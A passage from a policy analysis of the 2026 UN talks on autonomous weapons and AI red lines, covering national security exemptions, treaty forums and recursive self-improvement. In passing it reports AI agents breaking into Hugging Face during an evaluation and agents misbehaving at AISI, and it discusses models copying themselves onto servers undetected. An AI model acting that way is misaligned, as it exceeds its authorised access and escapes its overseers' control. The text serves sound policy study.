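The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute about who could speak. Russia objected to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations, most prominently the European Union, take the floor. Løvold (2026) had expected this the day before, in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Russia blocked the agenda, and the argument disrupted the opening day, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The dispute was not about weapons, but it used up time in a conference that had only five days to reach a decision.

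Schialer's proposal still won the support of a clear majority early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. The majority then weakened its own text step by step to find wording that Russia and the United States would accept. The table is based on the account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Square brackets in a UN draft mark words that states have not agreed on.

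| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | The main terms are all in brackets. "Consider and formulate" is an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
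| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and much of this happened in closed meetings. But The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed to Agence France-Presse that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

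Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. This may well have been true, but it was also convenient, because nobody in Geneva could persuade the delegation to make a concession that only Moscow could authorise. The majority had no similar constraint to cite and kept making concessions.

Accounts differ on how to divide the blame. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering while American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. Løvold holds both countries responsible. These accounts are compatible, because a government that dislikes a proposal can still act constructively when another government is certain to block it. Other governments may have benefited in the same way. Bot Mutiny's summary lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye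 as also resisting a binding law, but it describes European and NATO states as supporting a protocol or willing to accept one. France and Germany are unlikely to have been in both groups unless their delegations told different people different things. Because one objection is enough to block a proposal in a consensus forum, nobody has to find out how many other states would have objected.

The conference also excluded several countries outside the convention from the negotiations. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair about it.

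### What the mandate contains

The parties gave the GGE a new round of meetings, in 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. The group will then recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Løvold says the mandate no longer mentions the division between prohibited and regulated weapons, because the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared from the text between 2:00 and 3:30 on the last night. Thöni still expects the division to survive. He told Agence France-Presse that the process should work out which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate instead.

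He is probably right, because the GGE's September report contains both prohibitions and limits, and no government has proposed a different structure. But the division now depends on habit and the president's interpretation. Russia reportedly objected to those words, so its delegates can argue in 2027 that nobody instructed the group to draft prohibitions. Thöni's description also fits the IHL-only version of the two-tier approach, but not the stricter versions that the ICRC and the campaign want.

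### Progress or failure

Officials who had to run the process were the most positive. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward in humanitarian disarmament, in a statement that Ziegler reproduced. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

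Almost everyone who had campaigned for a treaty considered the outcome a failure. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing. Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed to talk for a fourteenth year while the weapons "enable atrocities". A diplomat who attended had a more mixed view, telling Agence France-Presse that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility", according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

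The GGE's task has grown from possible measures to a complete text. In 2021 the Review Conference told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Its next substantial mandate, for work from 2024, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and the 2026 mandate is to elaborate an instrument. This is real progress, which the campaigners' statements mostly leave out. However, the verb is still "elaborate", as it was in 2021, and states have never agreed to negotiate.

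The parties will still have to accept the GGE's 2028 recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States will be able to refuse a binding protocol as they did in 2026. Løvold had predicted in October that the two countries would seek voluntary measures, a version of consensus that gave each of them a veto, and no firm deadline. They secured the veto and kept voluntary measures possible, but had to accept a two-year limit.

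So the new mandate improves the chances of a good text much more than the chances of a binding one. A good text would still have some value, because governments could take it to another forum.

The states that wanted a treaty also had a veto, but none used it. Stop Killer Robots had advised governments to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or did not specify an outcome, which it called "a meaningless waste of resources". If Austria or Brazil had followed this advice, the CCW talks would have ended, and supporters would have had to start again elsewhere. These states evidently preferred weak talks to starting again, perhaps because no government had offered to host a separate negotiation.

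### A vote in the General Assembly, or a treaty among the willing

In 2022, Human Rights Watch urged governments to leave the CCW and blamed the deadlock on four features of the forum: the parties did not share a purpose, any one of them could block a decision, nothing had a deadline, and some states kept trying to exclude civil society. The complaint about deadlines is less true now that the GGE has to finish in two years, but the other three apply to November 2026 almost as well as they did to 2022.

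Governments could go to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can vote to hold a treaty conference and no country has a veto. They did this for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In 2015, after the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed to agree on a final declaration, 138 states voted to set up a working group. The following year 123 voted to start negotiations. Delegates met for one week in March 2017 and for three more in June and July. The conference could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. One state voted against the final text and another abstained, and under a consensus rule the vote against would have stopped the treaty.

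Alternatively, willing states could negotiate outside the UN, as they did for mines and cluster munitions, again with a two-thirds rule. Human Rights Watch notes that delegates never had to use the rule in the mine talks and that they adopted the cluster munitions treaty by acclamation. The rule probably still affected the talks, because a delegate who knows that the others can outvote an objection has a reason to compromise. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the other delegates have to compromise instead.

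But the voting rule contributed less to the smooth talks than it appears to have. Only governments that endorsed a treaty could participate fully, so most of those that would have been outvoted did not attend. The nuclear-armed states likewise declined to attend the 2017 conference.

Leaving the CCW would therefore probably reduce participation. Blanchard and Goussac, who confidentially interviewed government representatives from every UN regional group, found that a small group of mostly Western states regard the CCW as the only forum in which they can discuss autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty have designed the General Assembly's discussions to be modest and to complement the GGE's work so that these states stay involved. In October 2026, 163 governments voted for the CCW to negotiate, but that vote does not show how many would support a rival process. Some would probably drop out,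 as 15 did between the first and second votes on nuclear weapons.

A different forum would also change what states discuss. The CCW confines the discussion to a subset of IHL. In the General Assembly, states have raised human rights law, unintended escalation and the spread of the weapons to new users, and most of those states consider the security questions outside the GGE's remit. A General Assembly treaty could therefore cover policing as well as war, but delegates would also have more to disagree about.

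Pakistan has suggested that the Conference on Disarmament, another UN-linked body in Geneva, should deal with the security questions. It also works by consensus, so Russia could block agreement there too. Voluntary initiatives avoid the veto. One example is the Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, whose organisers did not invite Russia in 2023 or 2024. But Blanchard and Goussac judge the results of such initiatives too general to change how states behave. At the 2024 summit, for instance, participants affirmed that military AI must comply with international law, but committed only to further discussion of how to ensure this.

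Blanchard and Goussac advise any government that wants an instrument to build on the GGE's text, wherever it hopes to negotiate, but they do not recommend a forum. This is sensible because states can take the text to a new forum even if Russia does not join them, and delegates there would not have to spend another decade defining an autonomous weapon.

The AI campaign could apply this lesson by arguing about the voting rule before the first meeting, because governments will not give up a veto once they have one. Accepting consensus may bring every major power to the talks without producing a binding agreement. If the organisers insist on voting instead, some of those powers will stay away, and whether that matters depends on what a treaty could do without them.

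### What a treaty without the leading powers achieves

A mine treaty is useful even if the countries with the largest armies don't join, because each new member reduces the harm on its own territory. By 2022, members had destroyed more than 55 million mines, although 33 states, including China, Russia and the United States, were outside the treaty.

The nuclear weapons treaty has a much weaker claim. It had 68 parties by October 2022, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, so it has not removed any warheads. Human Rights Watch credits it with strengthening the norm against nuclear weapons and setting new standards for helping victims. That may be so, but the chance of nuclear war depends almost entirely on countries that ignored the negotiations.

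A red line on loss of control would resemble the nuclear treaty, because only a few developers can build the most capable systems. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five such developers, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any given year. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. A treaty that bound one developer and eliminated its risk would reduce this to 7.8 per cent, and adding a hundred states that have no such developer would not reduce it further. A treaty that bound four of the five would reduce it to 2 per cent.

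Even the small benefit of binding one developer depends on how the other four react, and their reaction could easily matter more than the treaty's direct effect on the one it binds. If they saw a chance to get ahead and took slightly more risk, 2.5 per cent each instead of 2, the total risk would return to 9.6 per cent and the treaty would not have reduced it. They might instead become more careful because they had one fewer competitor. At 1.5 per cent each, the total would be 5.9 per cent.

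This is also the best reply to the pessimistic calculation. States without a leading developer add nothing by restraining themselves, but they may be able to restrain others through norms, access to their markets or control of supplies.

Weapons campaigners rely on norms. In 2022 Human Rights Watch reported that many of the 47 countries that had stocks of cluster munitions but had not joined the ban were phasing them out. But a norm works best when outsiders can see somebody break it, and journalists can photograph an unexploded bomblet much more easily than a training run. A norm on AI might work better through the people who build the systems. Some of them signed the Global Call, and a company would struggle to replace researchers who refused to cross a red line that most of the world had agreed on.

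Control over market access is a stronger form of pressure. The EU's AI Act already applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe, although the United States never agreed to it. If a large group of rich countries adopted the market restrictions that the Beijing statement and Aguirre propose, ignoring them could be expensive.

A market rule can take effect too late, because it normally applies when a company wants to sell something, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. To prevent a loss of control, members would have to make market access conditional on how companies train and test their models, including models they never sell. If a company refused to comply, members would also have to be willing to do without the best AI systems and face retaliation from Washington.

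States could use supply chains to constrain a developer earlier, before it trains a model. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both of the 2026 calls for control and evaluation of frontier AI. In principle, one medium-sized member could therefore do more about loss of control than the hundred states in the example, but the United States also has leverage over ASML because the company's machines contain American components. It has used that leverage to restrict sales to China, and the Netherlands would find it very difficult to turn the same controls against American developers. Cutting off supplies would also give every country outside the treaty a reason to build its own supply chain.

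Given these replies, a treaty without the leading powers could be worth more than the calculation implies, but it would still not be a good substitute for an agreement between the United States and China, which would cover most of the developers that matter. For loss of control, the talks that Trump and Xi agreed to start are therefore more promising than a campaign for another fifty signatures, though the talks have produced no binding rule.

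The other two red lines would gain more from wide membership. A model that copies itself could run on rented servers in almost any country, so each government that required its cloud companies to look for unauthorised copies would reduce the number of places where one could run undetected. An attacker seeking weapons of mass destruction needs laboratories, equipment and ingredients, whichever country's model they consult, and each member could control those on its own territory.

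## National security exemptions

A government might agree to search its cloud companies for unauthorised copies of an AI model but still want its own army and intelligence services left alone. Negotiators usually handle this with a national security exemption, a clause that excludes military, defence or security activities from a law or treaty. The EU's AI Act, the first binding international treaty on AI and two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI all contain one. Governments adopted all four, whereas the CCW talks, which are about military systems, have produced no binding rule. Campaigners for AI red lines may therefore be tempted to offer armies an exemption too.

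### How the clauses are written

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption, because a system that an army shares with the police remains subject to the Act. But the exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a private contractor as well as the ministry that hired it. EU AI Act's *Recital 24* justifies the exemption partly on the ground that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states.

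EU member states got a national security exception into the AI Act near the end of the negotiations, according to the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). In 2020 the EU's highest court had ruled that governments could exempt activities from EU law on national security grounds only if no private company was involved. The following year, member states tried to write a broader exception into a proposed privacy regulation, and the AI Act uses almost the same wording. Vogiatzoglou thinks the exception arguably conflicts with the court's rulings, so a future judgment could narrow it.

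The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 contains three exemptions (European Commission, 2025). Governments need not apply the convention to national security activities, on the understanding that they still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. Research is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. National defence is outside the convention altogether, because the Council's Statute excludes it.

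It is less clear who asked for the national security exemption. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a blanket exemption. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly wanted to limit it, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain pressed for a different limit, on the convention itself, so that it would cover only public bodies. The final text requires governments to address risks from private companies but lets each government choose how.

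In March 2024, the United States proposed UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which defines the systems in its title as those "in the non-military domain". An American official told reporters that the Biden administration had chosen to discuss military uses on a separate track, according to Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024).

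One paragraph of that resolution comes close to a red line. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", and this wording has the same form as the IHL-only test for prohibited weapons. The paragraph refers to AI systems in general, so one could argue that it applies to armies. But *The UN General Assembly Adopts US-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure and Trustworthy*, a legal note, treats the whole resolution as non-military.

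Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance. Its exemption grew during the negotiations:

- In February, United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) contained no military exclusion.
- The second revision of United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) used the words "non-military domain" only to describe an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact.
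- The third revision, of 24 June, added that the resolution did not concern military AI, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted.
- In July the United Nations draft extended the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. This wording survived into UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

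The drafts do not identify the governments that wanted these changes. The result is awkward for the red-lines campaign because two of the best-known supporters of AI red lines lead a UN panel that is not allowed to study military AI. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who helped start the dialogues behind the Beijing statement, and Maria Ressa, who announced the Global Call. When they briefed the General Assembly in June 2026, India asked for "strict adherence" to the panel's mandate and scope, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

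### Did the exemptions get these texts adopted?

If states could agree only because the military was excluded, they should fail to agree on texts that include it. The table adds two non-binding texts on military AI to the comparison.

| Text | Military AI | Legal force | How governments decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Exempt | Binding | Qualified majority, with the European Parliament | Adopted |
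| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Exempt | Binding on states that join | Each state chooses whether to join | Adopted and open for signature |
| Resolution 78/265, 2024 | Exempt | Not binding | No vote | Adopted |
| Resolution 79/325, 2025 | Exempt | Creates UN bodies, but no limits on AI | No vote | Adopted |
| Resolution 80/58 on military AI, 2025 | In scope | Not binding | Majority vote | Adopted, 167 to 5 |
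| Military AI summit declaration, February 2026 | In scope | Not binding | Each state chooses whether to sign | 35 of 85 countries signed |
| CCW protocol on autonomous weapons | In scope | Would bind states that join | Consensus | No agreement |

Resolution 80/58, the most useful comparison, concerned only military AI and passed easily, although the United Nations recorded votes against it from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The General Assembly can therefore adopt a text on military AI when the text is not binding and needs only a majority. The mine and cluster munitions treaties show that states can also agree on binding rules for armies when objectors have no veto. The CCW's consensus rule and the prospect of binding law explain its failure at least as well as its military subject does.

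An exemption does not guarantee support. The United States did not block resolution 79/325, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members. The Republic reported that the vote was 117 to 2 and that an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The same month, the United States and China declined to sign the summit declaration, although it was not binding and asked states to share information on national oversight only "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

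The exemptions probably mattered most in Europe. Some exclusion was almost unavoidable, because neither the EU nor the Council of Europe has general authority over its members' defence. But EU governments wanted a broader exemption than the treaties required, one that also covered private contractors, and they might have resisted an AI Act without it. They never voted on such a version, so it is impossible to know whether it would have failed.

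The two resolutions also had the advantage of requiring very little of governments. One makes recommendations and the other arranges research and meetings. A red line would require states to stop doing something, so these resolutions are weak evidence that exempting armies would get a prohibition adopted.

### One model with three owners

Suppose three organisations in an EU country that has also joined the Council of Europe convention build the same AI model, which can install copies of itself on other computers without permission. A company builds it for sale, a contractor builds it only for a defence ministry, and an intelligence agency builds it for its own use. The results below come from applying the wording of each text.

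| | Company | Defence contractor | Intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In scope, with extra duties if the model poses "systemic risk" | Exempt | Exempt |
| Council of Europe convention | Partly in scope. The government must address the risks but chooses how. | Exempt as national defence | The government need not apply the convention, though human rights law still binds it. |
| Resolution 78/265 | In scope, but only as recommendations | Exempt | Unclear |
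| Resolution 79/325 | The panel may study the model. | The panel may not study it. | Unclear |

None of the four texts prohibits even the company's model. The AI Act only regulates it. The Council of Europe convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a government could doubt whether it applies to self-copying until a copy harms somebody.

If the contractor sold the same system to the police, the AI Act would apply. Vogiatzoglou expects companies that supply both markets to need at least two kinds of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. Article 2(3) exempts AI "systems", while the rules on systemic risk concern AI "models", so a regulator could try to argue that the contractor's model is still in scope. This would defeat much of what the member states asked for.

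Intelligence agencies are the hardest case under the UN resolutions because many are civilian bodies. The EU clause mentions national security, but the resolutions refer only to the military domain and do not define it, so it is unclear whether the term includes intelligence and other national security work. In 2024 Karakhanyan, an internet administrator, asked on a mailing list whether the same term in the Global Digital Compact covered general national security interests and intelligence or only active military interventions.

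Suppose a copy of the contractor's model reaches a commercial server in another country. It would be just as hard to find and delete as a copy of the company's model. But the AI Act probably would not apply even then, because nobody has sold the model or put it into civilian service. The CCW talks would not cover it either, because a program that copies itself is not an autonomous weapon. A legal review under Article 36 might catch it, but only if the ministry intended the model as a means of warfare, and the ministry would conduct the review itself.

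### What an exemption would do to each red line

A national security exemption would remove much of the value of a red line on self-replication, because copies can leave the organisation that made them. In 2017 WannaCry, an ordinary self-spreading program, disrupted British hospitals and infected computers in about 150 countries. It used a stolen attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed. The exemption would also free some of the organisations most tempted to cross the line, since military and intelligence agencies are among the most likely to want software that spreads through other people's computers.

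For **weapons of mass destruction**, an exemption would be a step backwards. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons bind armies above all, and an AI treaty that exempted armies might suggest that they may use AI to do what is otherwise forbidden. The older treaties would still apply, but a government under suspicion could exploit the confusion. Nuclear weapons are different because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states that hold them. A ban on AI that "facilitates" weapons of mass destruction would cover a model that helps those states' laboratories maintain warheads. Those states would demand an exemption or ask to leave nuclear weapons out of the ban, and campaigners would lose less by agreeing to the second request.

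National security exemptions would weaken the red line on loss of control the most. Armies have strong reasons to let AI act faster than people can supervise it, and secrecy reduces the chance that outsiders will notice a problem. In 2026, AISI published an account of misbehaviour by its own AI agents, but an intelligence agency would be very unlikely to do the same.

An exemption would also give developers a way around the rule, since a project banned as a commercial product might continue under a defence contract. Vogiatzoglou doubts that companies will find it profitable to build AI solely for national security to escape the AI Act, whose requirements are fairly basic. A ban on developing the most capable systems would cost companies far more, so they would have a much stronger reason to relabel their work as national security.

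Drafters should also be careful about where they put an exemption. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a prohibition to the AI Act on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The exemption in Article 2(3) applies to the whole Act, so it covers new prohibitions like this one without anyone having to argue that an army needs it. If the AI red lines were in a single treaty, writing a separate exemption for each line would at least force governments to justify each exemption.

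### The case for exempting armies

Companies build the most advanced AI models, and armies mostly adapt them. A treaty that covered only civilian AI would therefore cover most of the systems that worry the scientists behind the red lines. If exempting armies persuaded the United States and China to join, the treaty could reduce the danger much more than a stricter one that neither signed. It would also limit armies indirectly, since they could not adapt models that companies never trained.

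This argument holds as long as companies stay ahead. It weakens if the treaty gives governments a reason to take over the most dangerous work. It also assumes that an exemption would persuade the great powers to join, but the United States opposed the UN panel even though it excluded military AI. Military AI does not seem to be off limits for the United States or China, because Trump and Xi's November 2026 agreement to keep humans involved was specifically about it.

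Secrecy is a more practical concern. To check whether a military model can break into computers and copy itself, inspectors would have to learn which weaknesses it exploits, and an adversary with that knowledge could repair or use them. Governments may already keep their Article 36 reviews secret. In a June paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) insisted that any information exchange be voluntary and opposed "arbitrary international oversight". Many governments that would not vote with Russia probably feel the same about their own cyber forces.

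Governments also worry about deterrence. A state that gives up a capability is worse off if its rival secretly keeps it, and software is much easier to hide than missiles. At the February summit the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that Russia and China were "moving very fast" and that this made it urgent to develop military AI, but also to use it responsibly, according to Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises a Chinese reporter who attributed the American refusal to join the declaration to a wish to protect the country's technological lead.

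Deterrence is a strong reason to keep weapons that work, but a poor reason to keep a system that its owner cannot stop, because such a system also threatens its owner. The deterrence argument therefore has some force for self-replication, which an army might value and believe it can contain, but little for loss of control. An army would still want to develop systems close to that red line, and would object to outsiders deciding how close it could go.

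### Possible compromises

States could accept an obligation of result without inspections. A state would then break the rule if the forbidden thing happened, however careful it had been. For example, each state could promise that no AI system under its control, military or civilian, will copy itself onto a computer without its operator's authorisation. It could choose its own precautions and keep them secret. Even Russia's paper lists limits on operation and timely deactivation as ways to keep military AI under human control, though it leaves the choice to each state. But other governments might learn of a breach only after a copy had escaped. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years.

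Red lines could have a narrower national security exemption. ECNL (2023), a civil society organisation, pointed out that human rights treaties allow governments to restrict rights for national security, but only if each restriction is set out in law, necessary and proportionate. A red line could similarly excuse armies from publishing test results without excusing them from the prohibition. Drafters could also borrow the EU court's 2020 distinction and exempt only what governments do without private companies. In the three-owner example, the red line would then apply to the contractor but still not to the agency. This change would be significant because governments depend on companies for advanced AI.

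In 2024, the United States planned to discuss military AI separately, and the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject that December (UNODA, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*). But the United States opposed the follow-up resolution a year later (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). States met in Geneva in June 2026 but reached no consensus. Their ideas ranged from voluntary pledges to a binding ban on AI in targeting (Arms Control Association, *UN Members Discuss AI Military Domain*, 2026), and Russia rejected anything binding.

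A promise of separate military rules is worth little without a deadline. A treaty could make its exemption expire after, say, three years if states had not agreed on equivalent rules for armies. The two sets of rules would still need a boundary, and António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses is blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

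The Biological Weapons Convention has no national security exemption. Its members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop or keep biological weapons. The convention can be this strict because it permits activities based on their purpose, not on who carries them out. A military or university laboratory may grow a dangerous germ to test a vaccine, but not to make a weapon.

AI red lines could work the same way. For example, a treaty could let any organisation test self-replication in a sealed facility but forbid all organisations to release a model that replicates itself without authorisation. Armies could then continue their defensive research without a special exemption. An absolute red line on loss of control would require armies to give up only something that none of them should want. A red line on self-replication would be harder to negotiate, because cyber forces may want software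 that spreads by itself, and they would have to accept that it could not include AI models.

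## How deployment narrows what can still be prohibited

An army can renounce self-spreading AI software much more easily before it has bought the software, trained people to use it and planned operations around it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have argued since 2013 that a ban has to come before armies make these commitments. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that Robert in den Bosch, the GGE's chair, also warned in March 2026 of reaching a stage "where you're too late".

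The ICRC agrees that the risks will be far harder to contain once armies have deployed these weapons widely. But the same ICRC paper cites the treaties on chemical weapons, mines and cluster munitions as proof that bans can work, and states agreed all three after decades of use. Wide deployment clearly doesn't rule out a ban, so the argument needs a mechanism to explain when it does. The usual one has five steps:

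1. Early use shows that a technology has military or commercial value.
2. Budgets and doctrine form around it.
3. Rivals adopt it so as not to fall behind.
4. Governments defend the systems they now own.
5. Negotiators narrow the proposed ban until it leaves those systems out.

### Drones in Ukraine and targeting software in Iran

In the war in Ukraine, jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have fitted drones with software that can finish an attack after the link fails. In 2017, Horowitz and Macdonald listed this military advantage of autonomy as one reason autonomous weapons would be harder to ban than mines.

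How much of this counts as an autonomous weapon is less clear. Stop Killer Robots says autonomous weapons are now being deployed in Ukraine. Le Poidevin writes more cautiously of "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" there and in Sudan and Gaza. Under the GGE's September report, a drone that searches for vehicles by itself is an autonomous weapon, but one that completes an attack on a vehicle its pilot has already picked is not. That exception therefore leaves out a use of autonomy that both armies already depend on.

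Maven, the Palantir software that American forces used in the Iran war, belongs to a different category. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours after the war began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Journalists citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

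Maven is a decision-support system, which means it helps people choose targets but does not attack anything itself. No version of the two-tier approach covers it. A rate of a thousand targets in a day does not by itself show that nobody exercised judgement. That is one target every 86 seconds, but 14 people working around the clock could spend 20 minutes checking each one. If there were only a few officers, they would have had little time for each target.

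Systems like Maven could affect a treaty on autonomous weapons. A government used to the pace of targeting they allow has a reason to resist any standard of human control that would require slower decisions, even if the standard formally applies only to weapons.

### Budgets, doctrine and rivals

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. It aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November reported in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The GGE will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting its instrument. By the time it makes a recommendation, the American delegation may represent a military that has had this command for a year.

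Militaries can also fund a technology and build doctrine around it before anyone has shown that it works. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's plan to connect all its forces through shared data, with AI interpreting it for commanders. The plan would also bring nuclear command and communications into the same system. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending a framework to guide the programme's investments and measure its progress.

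The Dutch defence minister argued in February that developing military AI had become urgent because Russia and China were moving so fast. Fujimoto and Benz compare the present with the early Cold War, when the United States built up its nuclear stockpile to preserve its lead and the Soviet Union closed the gap anyway. But in their account, this rivalry eventually led to arms control because each side's new weapons made the other's deterrent less secure. One result was the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which eliminated a whole class of weapons that both sides had deployed. An arms race can therefore give rivals a reason to accept limits, though those limits can lapse. The intermediate-range treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

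A red line in a company's terms of use is easier to challenge than one in a treaty, because the government is also the customer. Varella describes the US government's dispute with Anthropic over its terms of use in early 2026, which shows how a limit can come under pressure once a military relies on a product. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the Minab strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike, according to The Next Web.

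### What the weapons draft lost, and when

Governments' support for a weapons ban seems to depend more on what they think they need in a war than on what weapons they already own, and those perceived needs can change after a ban as well as before one. Five European countries decided to leave the mine treaty in 2025. One of them, Finland, had destroyed more than a million mines after joining, but it left because it feared Russia, which is the reason Le Poidevin gives for the withdrawals in general.

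The weapons talks provide little evidence that deployment shrinks the definition. The GGE's definition of an autonomous weapon is still broad enough to include naval missile defences. The prohibited tier is narrow, but the group had reached nearly the same conclusion by 2019, before the invasion of Ukraine. Stop Killer Robots complains that the GGE's text does not address weapons that target people, but these were never in the group's prohibited tier, so deployment cannot have removed them.

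Deployment probably influenced the regulated tier more than the prohibited one. The September rewording of "human control" followed Israel's objection to continuous control, which would be a problem for air defences already in service. The duties on systems that armies own therefore became looser, while the list of prohibited systems hardly changed.

Opposition also began before most of the weapons existed. The American and British delegations already disliked Stuart Russell's argument for a ban in 2015. A government may refuse to ban a weapon merely because it expects the weapon to be useful. If so, campaigners had less chance of winning a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013 than they believed, and later deployment explains only part of their failure.

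Support for negotiations grew as autonomous weapons spread, so the opportunity to agree on rules did not simply shrink in those years. Visible use made more governments want rules, much as laser weapons nearing sale had helped the ban on blinding lasers. It also gave the military powers more to lose from those rules.

### AI research inside the laboratories

AI companies have gone through a similar process much faster. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the code at the leading AI developers. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). If an agent's workday were equal to a person's, which is far from certain, agents would be doing about three quarters of the work.

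In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It also says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down together, which they said did not yet exist.

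Deployment's effect on a proposed red line is easier to see with AI self-improvement than in the weapons talks. The Beijing statement and the Global Call both included unauthorised self-improvement in their red lines. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes self-improvement as a spectrum. One end consists of things Anthropic and others have done for years, such as using models to speed up calculations on their chips or to write code that filters data. The other end is "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which a model builds its successor, and that model builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei wants to prevent full RSI but regards the existing practices as unremarkable.

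This is how the fifth step is supposed to work, since the new line prohibits nothing that companies already do. It may also be the better line, because a ban on code that filters data would make nobody safer. But the people drawing the line also profit from the activities it permits. In 2028, some things that now seem alarming will probably seem unremarkable, and companies could use the same argument to move the line again.

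### Weapons that states banned after using them

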